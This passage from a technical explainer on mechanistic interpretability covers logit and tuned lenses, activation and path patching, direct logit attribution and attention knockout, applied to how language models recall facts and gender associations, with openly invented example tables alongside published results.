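Applying it after each layer at the end of the Barcelona prompt gives a series of rankings in which "Spain" should rise at some depth. It is less useful at the position of "Barcelona" itself, because there the model is predicting the next token, which in this prompt is a comma.

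The method worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that it fails on several later models. On one example text, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the word the model had just read.

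Early layers mislead for two main reasons. First, leaving out the later layers amounts to assuming that they add nothing, but their average contribution may be far from zero and the model may rely on it. Second, layers represent the same information differently, so a matrix fitted to the last layer is the wrong one for reading layer 5. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of the activations differ more the more layers lie between them, and often change sharply at the last layer. The resulting errors are systematic. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average prediction of the lens differed from that of the full model by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while the smallest and largest Pythia models that Belrose and colleagues compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

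Their tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(x^{l}) = \text{LogitLens}\big(A_l\, x^{l} + b_l\big)$$

The vector $b_l$ approximates the average contribution of the skipped layers, and the matrix $A_l$ converts the layer's representation into the form that the output matrix takes as input. Training adjusts both so that the lens's prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It does not use correct answers, so it does not push the lens to learn facts that the model has not learned. The tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens in every model family tested and was much less biased. When the experimenters removed directions that strongly affected the lens's prediction, the model's output also tended to change.

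The correction complicates the study of associations. Because $A_l$ is trained to predict the final answer, it could in principle learn to turn traces of "Barcelona" into "Spain" at a layer where the model has not yet done so. If the tuned lens shows "Spain" at layer 6 and the plain lens shows it at layer 18, the country may become available at any layer between them. Both lenses also require a concept that corresponds to a word, and a property such as credibility has no obvious token to look for.

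### Patching the stream by layer and position

Patching by layer extends the three-run experiment to every combination of layer and position. For each combination, the researcher replaces the residual stream after that layer at that position and records the recovery. The following invented values are for a 24-layer model that processes the Beijing prompt with patches from the Barcelona run.

| Position of the patch | Layer 2 | Layer 8 | Layer 14 | Layer 20 |
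|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Tokens in between | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last token | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.98 |

The effect moves from the city to the last token between layers 8 and 20, so attention heads in that range must carry the information. After layer 20, the city's position no longer matters because the heads have already copied the information from it. The table doesn't show where the model works out the country, because patching at layer 2 and at layer 8 both give a recovery close to 1. At layer 2 the patch probably restores the name "Barcelona", which later layers still have to turn into "Spain", while at layer 8 it may restore the country itself.

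To find which layers add the concept, a researcher patches each layer's output instead of the whole stream. If the MLP layer at depth 6 adds the country, inserting its output from the Barcelona run into the Beijing run should make "Spain" more likely. The effect is usually much smaller than that of patching the whole stream, because the stream accumulates contributions from many layers.

### Causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL

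Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) established this approach for facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers, and 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle". They corrupted the subject, "Space Needle", with random noise, using ten noise samples per prompt. This lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, which they report as a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the clean activations at one place at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

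| Restored activations | Token | Centre of the peak | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after one layer | Last of the subject | Layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last of the subject | Layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last of the subject | | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last of the prompt | Layer 32 | 8.0 points |

Restoring a single vector at layer 15 thus recovered almost half of the probability that the noise had removed. An appendix gives the average probability after this restoration as 15.0%, which would be a gain of only 6.5 percentage points, so the exact height of the peak is uncertain. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, where restoring the last layer's stream necessarily returns the full answer, but the peak in the middle layers at the end of the subject was new.

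They restored MLP and attention outputs ten layers at a time because restoring a single layer had a negligible effect. The split between MLP and attention therefore describes broad bands of layers. Zhang and Nanda later found that restoring several layers together has a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one separately.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the MLP layers matter. Meng and colleagues restored the stream at one layer but held the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noisy run. Restoring a low layer then lost its effect, while restoring a higher layer kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no similar gap. A clean subject at a low layer therefore helps only if the MLP layers above can process it, and most of that processing is complete by the higher layers.

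This led them to hypothesize that middle MLP layers receive a representation of the subject at its last token and add stored properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. Traces of larger models looked similar, though attention had a more visible role in the first layers.

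Some prompts differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word. "Mitsubishi" mattered more than "Electric" for the location of Mitsubishi Electric, and the model seems to have relied mainly on "Madame" to predict where Madame de Montesson died. In one uncertain case, no part of the subject was decisive, and the model apparently used the word "performing" to predict that the person played the piano. Someone tracing Barcelona should therefore patch every token of the subject and check individual prompts before relying on the average.

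### Separating a concept from the language of the answer

A patch that makes the right answer more likely may carry several things at once. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used prompts for which the model's answer shows whether the patch carried the concept, the target language or both. In one prompt, Llama 2 7B had to translate the word for "book" from German to Italian, and in the other, the word for "lemon" from French to Chinese. Each prompt began with five example translations. For 200 pairs of prompts, the experimenters took the stream at the last token of the first prompt and inserted it into the second at the same layer.

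| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese | nothing |
| 12 to about 16 | "lemon" in Italian | the output language |
| About 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian | the language and the concept |

So at the last token, the model determines the output language several layers before the concept. An ordinary score for the correct answer would not have separated these two steps. To avoid missing valid translations, Dumas and colleagues looked up the words for each concept in a multilingual dictionary and added up the probabilities of their first tokens.

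The concept reaches the prompt's last token at layer 16, but the model may form it at a different layer. In a second experiment, they patched the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer upwards. When the patch began at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered "book" in Chinese, so the patch had changed the concept but not the language. This range of layers does not show where the model forms the concept either, because patching from layer 0 upwards in effect swaps the input word, and after layer 15 the prompt's last token no longer reads from the patched position.

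They then averaged the activations for one concept over prompts in five input languages and inserted the average. The probability of the right translation rose, whereas it should have fallen if each language had its own version of the concept. The same happened in five other models, including Llama 2 70B. This is good evidence that languages share a concept representation when a model translates single words. It is weaker evidence for longer texts, where a word's meaning depends on its surroundings.

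### Comparing specific and general concepts

*Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs* (Almeida, Zhu and Ning, 2026) used layer patching on a much larger set of concepts to see whether specific concepts appear at a different depth from general ones. Its hierarchies of animals, foods and trees contain 241 concepts, such as food, dish and stew, with 892 source prompts. It tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights.

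One source prompt defines turmeric as a yellow spice, and the matching target prompt is "The color of a cherry is". The experimenters insert the stream at "turmeric" into the position of "cherry" and measure how much the score of "yellow" rises, which gives an effect $\Delta(l)$ for each layer $l$. They keep the five layers with the largest effects and calculate a weighted average of their numbers:

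$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, l_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\Delta(l_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{\Delta(l_j)}}$$

The value for a concept is the average over its nouns.

In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and category, between 61% and 78% of the specific concepts had a lower centre of gravity than the general concept directly above them. Across all 18, the share ranged from 22% for trees in Llama-2-7B to 89% for trees in Gemma-2-9B. A test of the differences in depth was significant in 16 combinations, and a simple count of which concept came first was significant in 14. So specific concepts have a moderate tendency to come earlier, but knowing that "stew" lies below "dish" in the hierarchy is not enough to predict its layer in a given model.

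The measure limits what these results can show about storage. An early centre of gravity may reflect a swapped input word more than any stored property. Almeida and colleagues call their measure a logit difference, but it compares one word's score across two runs without subtracting the score of a wrong answer, so a patch that raised the scores of all colours would count as an effect. The language model Grok-3 arranged the hierarchies and wrote the prompts, and one person checked them.

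The averaging can also place a concept at a layer that has no effect. If layers 2, 3, 4, 26 and 27 have equal effects and layers 5 to 25 have none, the centre of gravity is 12.4. The exponential weights can instead concentrate the average on one layer. If one layer has an effect of 5 and the other four have 2, that one layer gets 83% of the weight.

When Almeida and colleagues patched single attention heads, the share of specific concepts that came first varied from 0% to about 80% between combinations. They infer that concepts are spread across heads, but acknowledge that patching one head at a time may have too small an effect to measure. The variation could also come from noisy measurement.

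### Whether a peak shows storage

A peak in the patching effect shows that restoring activations at that layer is enough to recover the model's answer, but earlier layers may have produced the information that the patch restored. For example, an MLP layer around layer 17 could pass the test that Meng and colleagues used even if it only converted an already retrieved "Seattle" into another format.

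The shape of the peak in the stream may have another explanation. The noise corrupted all the tokens of "Space Needle", but the patch restored only the last one. At a low layer, the clean vector at that token contains little information about the earlier tokens, so restoring it has little effect. The effect rises as attention brings in information from the rest of the name, then falls once higher layers have already read the corrupted version. The peak would then mark the interval between assembling the name and reading the answer, and the model could store the fact in any of several layers in that interval. For a one-token name such as "Barcelona", the effect would start near its maximum at the lowest layer, as in the invented grid. Experiments on activations alone cannot settle the separate dispute over whether causal tracing identifies the weights that hold a fact.

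A preprint also questions the assumption that each concept has one best layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, examined seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. For each concept he collected 250 pairs of contrasting texts, A and B, and measured how far apart their activations lie at each layer:

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar{x}_A^{\,l} - \bar{x}_B^{\,l} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{tr}\,\Sigma_A^{l} + \text{tr}\,\Sigma_B^{l}\big)}}$$

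The numerator is the distance between the two average activations, and the denominator measures the spread within each group. Each peak of this curve, together with the layers around it up to the neighbouring low points, forms one zone. Concepts had 2.20 zones per model on average. The directions that separated the texts at a shallow and a deep peak were usually quite different, with average cosine similarities from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, where 1 means the same direction. The number of zones depends on the minimum height a peak must reach to be counted. In GPT-2 XL, lowering this minimum from 10% to 0.5% of the largest separation raised the total number of zones for the seven concepts from 7 to 10.

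In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the best place to remove a concept's direction was after its zone, because removal weakened the concept about equally at many depths and late removal did the least damage to other abilities. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models. These results contradicted Henry's prediction that removal would work best in the middle of the zone. Probes taken just after a zone did better than probes at the peak in 69% of 493 cases, but a comparison with equally deep layers was near chance (53%), which suggests that the advantage comes from depth rather than the zone's boundary.

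The evidence for separate peaks in separability is reasonably broad, but the evidence that they affect the model's behavior is weak. Removing the direction that defines a peak necessarily reduces the separation at that layer, so only the effect that persists in later layers is informative. In a small test on next-word predictions, removal at the peaks had no more effect than removal at matched control layers. One language model wrote all the contrasting texts, and some of the pairs for moral valence contrasted good with bad instead of moral with neutral. None of the seven predictions Henry published beforehand was confirmed. The second version of the preprint, from August 2026, withdraws several claims made in the first, including a higher average of 3.4 zones. The preprint has a single author, who also wrote the validation study it relies on. The results are a reason to look for a second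 peak, but they don't yet reliably show where to intervene.

### Choosing the layers to examine further

The next stage needs pairs of layer and position, because layer 15 may do unrelated work at the city's token and at the last token, and a score summed over positions would hide this. One practical approach is to patch the residual stream at every layer and position, note where the effect moves from one position to another, and then patch each layer's attention and MLP outputs at the positions that mattered. Probes and lenses can help explain the result, but their evidence alone should not be used to keep or exclude a layer.

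To decide which effects are large enough, the researcher needs to know how large they can be by chance. One way to estimate this is to patch between prompts about two Spanish cities, such as Madrid and Barcelona. The score of "Spain" minus the score of "China" should hardly change, so any changes show the size of unrelated effects. These changes must stay unnormalized, because normalizing would divide them by the gap between the two prompts, which is close to zero. A layer is a candidate if its effect on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts clearly exceeds this level on prompts that were not used to choose the threshold.

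The excluded layers also need to be tested together. Suppose four of 40 layers pass, and inserting their outputs jointly gives a recovery of 0.85. If the other 36 jointly give 0.05, it is reasonable to continue with the four. If they give 0.35, either many small contributions add up to an effect the search would miss, or large effects within individual layers cancelled out when each layer was tested alone. It is then better to keep more layers, even though the next stage will take longer.

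A broad peak can have several causes. In the stream, a plateau is normal, since the information stays available until later layers have used it. Patching ten layers at a time spreads one layer's effect over about ten neighbouring values, so the researcher should repeat the test with narrower windows. Averaging also broadens a peak when prompts peak at different layers, which the curves for individual prompts will show. If patching one output at a time still produces small effects across many layers for a single prompt, the model probably builds up the answer gradually, and the researcher should keep the whole range for the next step.

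When there are two peaks, the researcher can first check whether they occur at the same position and on the same prompts. An early peak at the city and a late one at the end of the prompt usually mean that the model processes the subject and then copies the result. Two peaks at one position may reflect different information, such as the language and the concept in the translation prompts. To test whether the later layers depend on the earlier ones, the researcher can restore the early layer while holding the outputs of the later layers at their Beijing values. If the effect disappears, the early layer affects the answer through the later ones. If most of the effect remains, there is a second route to the answer, and the researcher has to trace both.

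## Finding the attention heads and MLP layers

The layer search leaves a few pairs of layer and position, such as layer 8 at "Barcelona" and layer 18 at the end of the prompt. Each layer contains one MLP layer and often dozens of attention heads, so the next step is to find which of these account for the effect. Researchers have four main tools for this. Patching measures how much the answer depends on one component. Direct logit attribution measures how much a component directly adds to the answer's score. Attention blocking tests whether needed information passes between two positions, and path patching tests a single connection between two components.

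### Patching one head or MLP layer

The three runs are the same as in the layer search, but the researcher replaces the output of only one head or one MLP layer. An MLP layer's output is the vector it adds to the stream at the chosen position. Heads take slightly more care because their results sit side by side in one long vector per layer, which an output matrix then combines. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tables of data, replaces one head's slice of this vector before the output matrix combines it with the others.

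Their results also show why one should keep the sign of each effect. One head recovered 13.2% of the gap between the runs, but two others had larger effects in the opposite direction (25.5% and 18.5%), which a ranking by positive recovery alone would have missed.

When hundreds of heads are tested, some will score well by chance. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies a model that processes images and text, guards against this with three sets of prompt pairs. It patches each of the 1,152 heads alone on the first set, then patches the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together on the second set to decide how many to keep. It tests the chosen heads once on the third set and repeats every patch with the same number of random heads.

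A few attention heads can account for most of an effect. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines how Gemma-3-27B plans a rhyme at the end of a line. Patching five heads at the line break had about three-quarters of the effect of overwriting the whole residual stream there at the best layer. The experimenters chose these heads by how strongly each attended to the rhyming word, but tested them on only five prompt pairs.

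The effects of individual MLP layers can be harder to separate. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) removed one MLP layer at a time from GPT-2 small. The model still completed the sentences about John and Mary well unless the missing layer was the first. When they removed all the MLP layers after the first at once, the model could no longer do the task. A small effect from removing each MLP layer alone is therefore weak evidence that the MLP layers are irrelevant.

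### Direct logit attribution

The final stream is a sum of component outputs, so a researcher can calculate how much each one adds to the logit difference. Let $o_c$ be the output of component $c$ at the last position, $w_{\text{Spain}}$ and $w_{\text{China}}$ the columns of the output matrix $W_U$ for the two answers, and $s$ the number by which the final normalization divides the stream. Leaving out constant terms, the component's direct contribution is

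$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{1}{s}\; o_c \cdot \big(w_{\text{Spain}} - w_{\text{China}}\big)$$

This works like the logit lens, but for one component instead of the accumulated stream. A single run of the model gives the values for every head and MLP layer, without a counterfactual prompt.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, went one step further and split a head's contribution by the token from which it came. A head's output at the last position is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to:

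$$o_h = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \text{LN}(x_k)\, W_V W_O$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the head's attention to position $k$, $x_k$ is the stream there, and $W_V W_O$ are the weights that determine what the head copies. Projecting each term onto the answer separately might show, for example, that a head adds 1.5 to the score of "Spain", 1.4 from "Barcelona" and 0.1 from "Country". Chughtai and colleagues caution that this method is most reliable for short prompts, because in longer ones the model may store information about the city at tokens in between.

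Direct logit attribution leaves out any effect a component has through later ones. A later component can also write the opposite of what a head wrote, cancelling the head's large contribution before it reaches the output. It helps to compare the results with those from patching. A head with a large patching effect but a small direct contribution probably acts through other components.

### Blocking attention between positions

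Only attention can move information from "Barcelona" to the end of the prompt, so blocking it shows when the model depends on that transfer. A head calculates a score for every earlier token and turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax. To block attention from the last position to "Barcelona", the researcher sets that score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The weights on the remaining tokens then increase so that the total is still one.

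Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this method, which they called "attention knockout", in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They blocked all heads in several neighbouring layers at once, because information that cannot pass in one layer may already have passed in an earlier one.

Blocking attention to one token increases the attention to the others, and some of the damage may come from this extra attention. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* therefore repeats each block with matched random heads or with a neighbouring token. Changing the attention weights after the softmax avoids the problem, because attention to the other tokens stays the same. With either method, a block shows that the model depended on information from that position, but not what the information was.

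### Path patching

Patching a head changes everything that depends on it. Path patching restricts the change to one connection, from a sender to a receiver. Wang and colleagues introduced it for heads, and for the city prompts it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts and save all activations.
2. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but give the sender its output from the Beijing prompt. Hold every other head at its Barcelona output, let the MLP layers recompute, and save the input that the receiver would get.
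3. Run the Barcelona prompt once more and replace only the receiver's input with the saved one. Later components compute as usual, and the change in logit difference measures the connection.

Path patching holds the other heads fixed, which blocks every path through them, but it lets the MLP layers recompute. The "direct" effect it measures for a head therefore includes paths through MLP layers. Direct logit attribution leaves those paths out, so the two methods can disagree about the same head.

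The receiver can be the model's output or one of a head's three inputs. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. Wang and colleagues started at the output of GPT-2 small and found the three name movers and two heads that lower the right name's score. They then took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four earlier heads that keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name. These four heads don't write "Mary" to the output themselves, but without them the name movers would often copy the wrong name. Working backwards like this, they identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads.

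*Where's the Plan?* uses a two-stage version of patching to isolate the route from one position through a head to another. In the city example, the first stage would replace the residual stream at "Beijing" with the one from "Barcelona" and save the selected heads' resulting outputs at the last position. The second would insert only those outputs into an otherwise unmodified Beijing run. If the answer becomes "Spain", these heads carry enough information from the city to determine the answer. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to sets of paths, for instance to test whether the paths through two particular heads of a small model are unimportant. Automated circuit discovery repeats such tests over many connections.

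### How GPT models recall a fact

Geva and colleagues combined several of these tools to trace factual recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" ("Apple"). They concluded that recall has three steps.

**Attributes accumulate at the subject's last token.** They projected the residual stream at this token onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's input vectors. To find the source of these attributes, they zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers at that token. Zeroing early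 MLP layers in GPT-2 XL reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

**The relation reaches the last position.** Blocking the last position's attention to the tokens outside the subject, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. The largest drop came in earlier layers than the largest drop from blocking attention to the subject, even when the experimenters varied the order of subject and relation.

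**Attention extracts the answer.** Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. To see what passed along this route, Geva and colleagues checked whether the top token in an attention layer's output was the model's final answer. They counted a prompt if this happened in at least one layer of GPT-2 XL:

| Positions hidden from the last position | Prompts with an extracted answer |
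|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| The subject | 30.2% |
| Everything outside the subject | 31.5% |
| Everything except the subject's last token and the last position itself | 44.4% |

The same check on MLP layers at the last position gave 31.3%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own stream when attention extracted it, so attention did more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute. Extraction also depended on the earlier processing, since giving later attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers cut the extraction rate by up to half.

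The evidence for the order of these steps is strong, because blocking attention intervenes on the model and the results hold in both models. The evidence that early MLP layers supply the attributes is somewhat weaker. Zeroing a layer's output gives later layers an arbitrary value that they may never receive in normal use. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing heads gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, so they used average activations instead. Measuring the share of related words also depends on projecting intermediate vectors onto the vocabulary, which is least accurate in early layers. Geva and colleagues argue that this inaccuracy cannot explain the whole rise, since the share kept growing in the last layers, where the projection is more accurate.

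### Several weak contributions that add up

Geva and colleagues describe the last position as querying the subject for one attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8b, using 106 handwritten prompts about ten relations. They split each head's direct contribution by source token and sorted the heads by which tokens their contribution to the right answer came from.

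- Subject heads get at least ten times as much of it from the subject as from the relation. They often extract an attribute whether or not the prompt asks for it. One still adds to the score of "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan comes from.
- Relation heads get at least ten times as much from the relation. After "is in the country of", they raise many countries by similar amounts, whatever the subject.
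- Mixed heads draw on both.
- MLP layers at the last position also raise many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

Together, these contributions can produce the right answer even if none of them would alone. In the following invented example, the prompt asks which country Barcelona is in.

| Component | "Spain" | "France" | "Catalonia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | +2 | 0 | +2 |
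| Relation head | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| MLP layers | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Sum | +5 | +3 | +2 |

The subject head supports both "Spain" and "Catalonia", and the relation head supports both "Spain" and "France", so "Spain" is the only answer that both heads support. Answers with only one kind of support can still rank high in a real model. For the country of the Colosseum, Pythia-2.8b ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

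A search that only compares Barcelona with Beijing, or "Spain" with "France", misses the relation head. To find such heads, a researcher can also change the relation, for instance from "country" to "language", and record the scores of several answers. Chughtai and colleagues note that the circuit for John and Mary omits a similar part of the task, namely how the model determines that the answer should be a name.

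Their threshold of ten is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and the boundary of the mixed group is fuzzy. They did not measure how much each type of component matters to the model's accuracy. They did patch the top relation heads to test whether these causally depend on the subject, and performance did not fall on average. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads are less independent of the subject in larger models. The three types of heads also appeared in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b.

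### When the prompt contradicts the recalled fact

An attention head can favour the remembered answer without supplying it. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the false answer in 96% of cases. Direct logit attribution showed that a few heads in the later layers copied "Google". Two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, accounted for about 70% of the contributions in favour of "Apple".

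But these two heads attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its score, and they did little to raise the score of "Apple". They are also the two heads that worked against the right name in the sentences about John and Mary, so they seem to oppose copying in general. Someone who looked only at the difference between the scores of "Apple" and "Google" could easily mistake these heads for the place where the model recalls the iPhone's maker.

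Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to "Google" by five, which raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%. They chose the multiplier that gave the most factual answers, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. The intervention still supports their account that the heads influence the outcome by suppressing the word in the prompt.

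### How far the account extends to other models

Most of this evidence comes from GPT and Pythia models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated several of the experiments on 17 models, with 100 correctly recalled facts for each. When they added noise to the subject and restored single components at its last token, GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the expected effect in early MLP layers. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built from Qwen, early attention layers had a large effect too. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen recalls facts more through attention than through MLP layers.

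Their other experiments give a more mixed picture. In one, they restored the stream but held the outputs of selected attention or MLP layers at their noisy values. They selected the layers where the effect was most concentrated and measured how much of it disappeared:

| Model | MLP held at noisy values | Attention held at noisy values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
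| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | about 0% |

By this measure, MLP layers matter far more in Qwen as well. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can take other routes around a blocked layer. They place more weight on a third experiment, in which they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted words related to the subject, as Geva and colleagues did. Zeroing early attention in Qwen substantially reduced that count.

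That drop could occur even if Qwen's attention weights store no facts. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the model can only get the information that "Eiffel" came before through attention, and without the full name the MLP layers may be unable to retrieve facts about the tower. The exceptions also make it hard to attribute the difference to the model family. Zeroing early attention affected LLaMA-3.2-3B much as it affected Qwen, early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. The study is a good reason to test early attention in every new model, but its claim that attention is more important than MLP layers in Qwen remains uncertain.

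In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) ran causal tracing on two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and on two conventional models of similar size, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right, and every position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.

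All four models had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. The early site was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even when Park and Jo compared only facts that both kinds of model recalled with similar confidence. In Qwen and Dream, attention also contributed early, but less than the MLP layers did. Dream began training from Qwen's weights, so its resemblance to Qwen is expected. LLaDA was trained from scratch, so it is better evidence that the pattern does not depend on left-to-right training.

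Park and Jo restored several layers at a time and corrupted the subject with noise, which can exaggerate a peak in the middle layers. They also found that edits to the weights of both diffusion models worked best at the subject's last token, in early to middle layers that partly overlapped with the traced site. The broad division between early MLP layers and later attention thus appears in different kinds of models, but one cannot carry over exact layer numbers, or the share due to early attention, from one model to another.

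### Gender and occupation

An association between an occupation and a gender differs from a fact in that no single answer is correct. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used it to introduce a method that separates the effect of a word into the part that passes through a given head or neuron and the part that does not. Take a prompt $p$, "The nurse said that", and a second prompt $p'$, "The man said that". Let $m(p, c_{p'})$ be the score of "he" minus the score of "she" when the model processes $p$ but component $c$ has the activation it takes on $p'$. Then

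$$\text{total effect} = m(p', c_{p'}) - m(p, c_p)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = m(p, c_{p'}) - m(p, c_p)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = m(p', c_p) - m(p, c_p)$$

Activation patching measures a component's indirect effect. The direct effect is the change that remains when the word changes but the component's activation is held fixed. If the two do not add up to the total effect, the component's influence depends on activations in the rest of the model.

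Across three datasets, Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network carried most of the gender effect, and that components amplified or suppressed one another's effects. Scoring each head alone may therefore miss their combined effects. Gender may enter the model earlier than other attributes. Chughtai and colleagues left gender out of the facts they studied because the input vector of a name such as "Michael" probably already contains it.

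Later work partly supports the finding that effects are sparse. According to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), Yang and colleagues scored individual heads with standard stereotype tests in 2025 and found that a small subset contributed disproportionately to biased associations. Masking those heads reduced the measured bias with little loss of general performance. This is causal evidence, but masking can also reduce measured bias by making the model less certain about everything.

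Two other studies mostly identify candidates. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) compares how much heads attend to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words. In Qwen2.5-7B, this comparison locates three clusters of heads, around layer 8, in layers 14 to 16 and in layers 15 to 17. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compares activations for matching and mismatched pairs of occupation and pronoun, and finds by far the largest differences in layers 0 and 8. Both measurements can help choose heads to patch, but a head may attend to "nurse" without changing the pronoun, and a difference in layer 0 may largely reflect the different words in the prompts.

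Models also differ in which pronoun they associate with an occupation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the most likely pronoun for many occupations in ten models from the Llama, Olmo, Qwen and Gemma families. For "cashier", the most likely pronoun was "he" in five models, "she" in four and "they" in one. For "accountant", it was "he" in eight models, "she" in the 7-billion-weight Olmo model and "they" in the largest Llama model. Before searching for the heads behind a stereotype, one should check that the model has it, and record "they" as well as "he" and "she".

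### Does the head store the association or carry it?

Suppose patching, attribution and attention blocking all identify one head that reads from "Barcelona" and makes "Spain" more likely. The head may store the link between city and country in its own weights, or it may copy a country that an MLP layer has already written at the city's position. A researcher can investigate this by passing chosen vectors through $W_V W_O$, the weights that determine what the head writes when it attends to a token, and seeing which words come out.

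Wang and colleagues did this to test whether the name movers copy. They took the stream at a name after the first MLP layer, passed it through the head's weights and the output matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A head that scored this high on countries would be like head C of the invented network, which copies any country it receives.

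To test whether attention heads store facts, Geva and colleagues applied each head's weights to the subject's input vectors, before any layer had processed them. For 30.2% of the extracted answers in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's weights placed the answer among the ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the matching subject-answer pairs were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads held hundreds of them. This suggests that attention weights store part of the model's knowledge, contrary to the common view that only MLP layers do. However, the test only approximates what the heads do, because they normally receive processed vectors. Some matches may also arise by chance, since the test tries several subject tokens and heads. Pairing subjects with the wrong answers would show roughly how many.

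The starting vector determines what such a test can show:

| Vector passed through the head's weights | Strongest output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Input vector of "Barcelona" | "Barcelona" | The head copies the city's name |
| Input vector of "Spain" | "Spain" | The head copies countries |
| Input vector of "Barcelona" | "Spain" | The head's weights probably contain the link |
| Stream at "Barcelona" after many layers | "Spain" | The link may be in the head or in an earlier component |

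Chughtai and colleagues tested their subject heads on streams that earlier layers had already processed, as in the last row. Their results show that a head can read "basketball" from the vector for Michael Jordan, but not whether the head or an MLP layer supplied the sport.

A head can also matter because of where it attends. To separate this from what it copies, we can insert its attention weights from the Beijing run while keeping the Barcelona values, and then do the reverse. For our two prompts the attention should hardly differ, since the city is at the same position, so any large effect should come from the values. In many recent models, several heads share the same keys, so changing those keys affects all of those heads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* examines a model in which four heads share each set of keys, so it changes what one head reads without changing the keys that the other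 three use.

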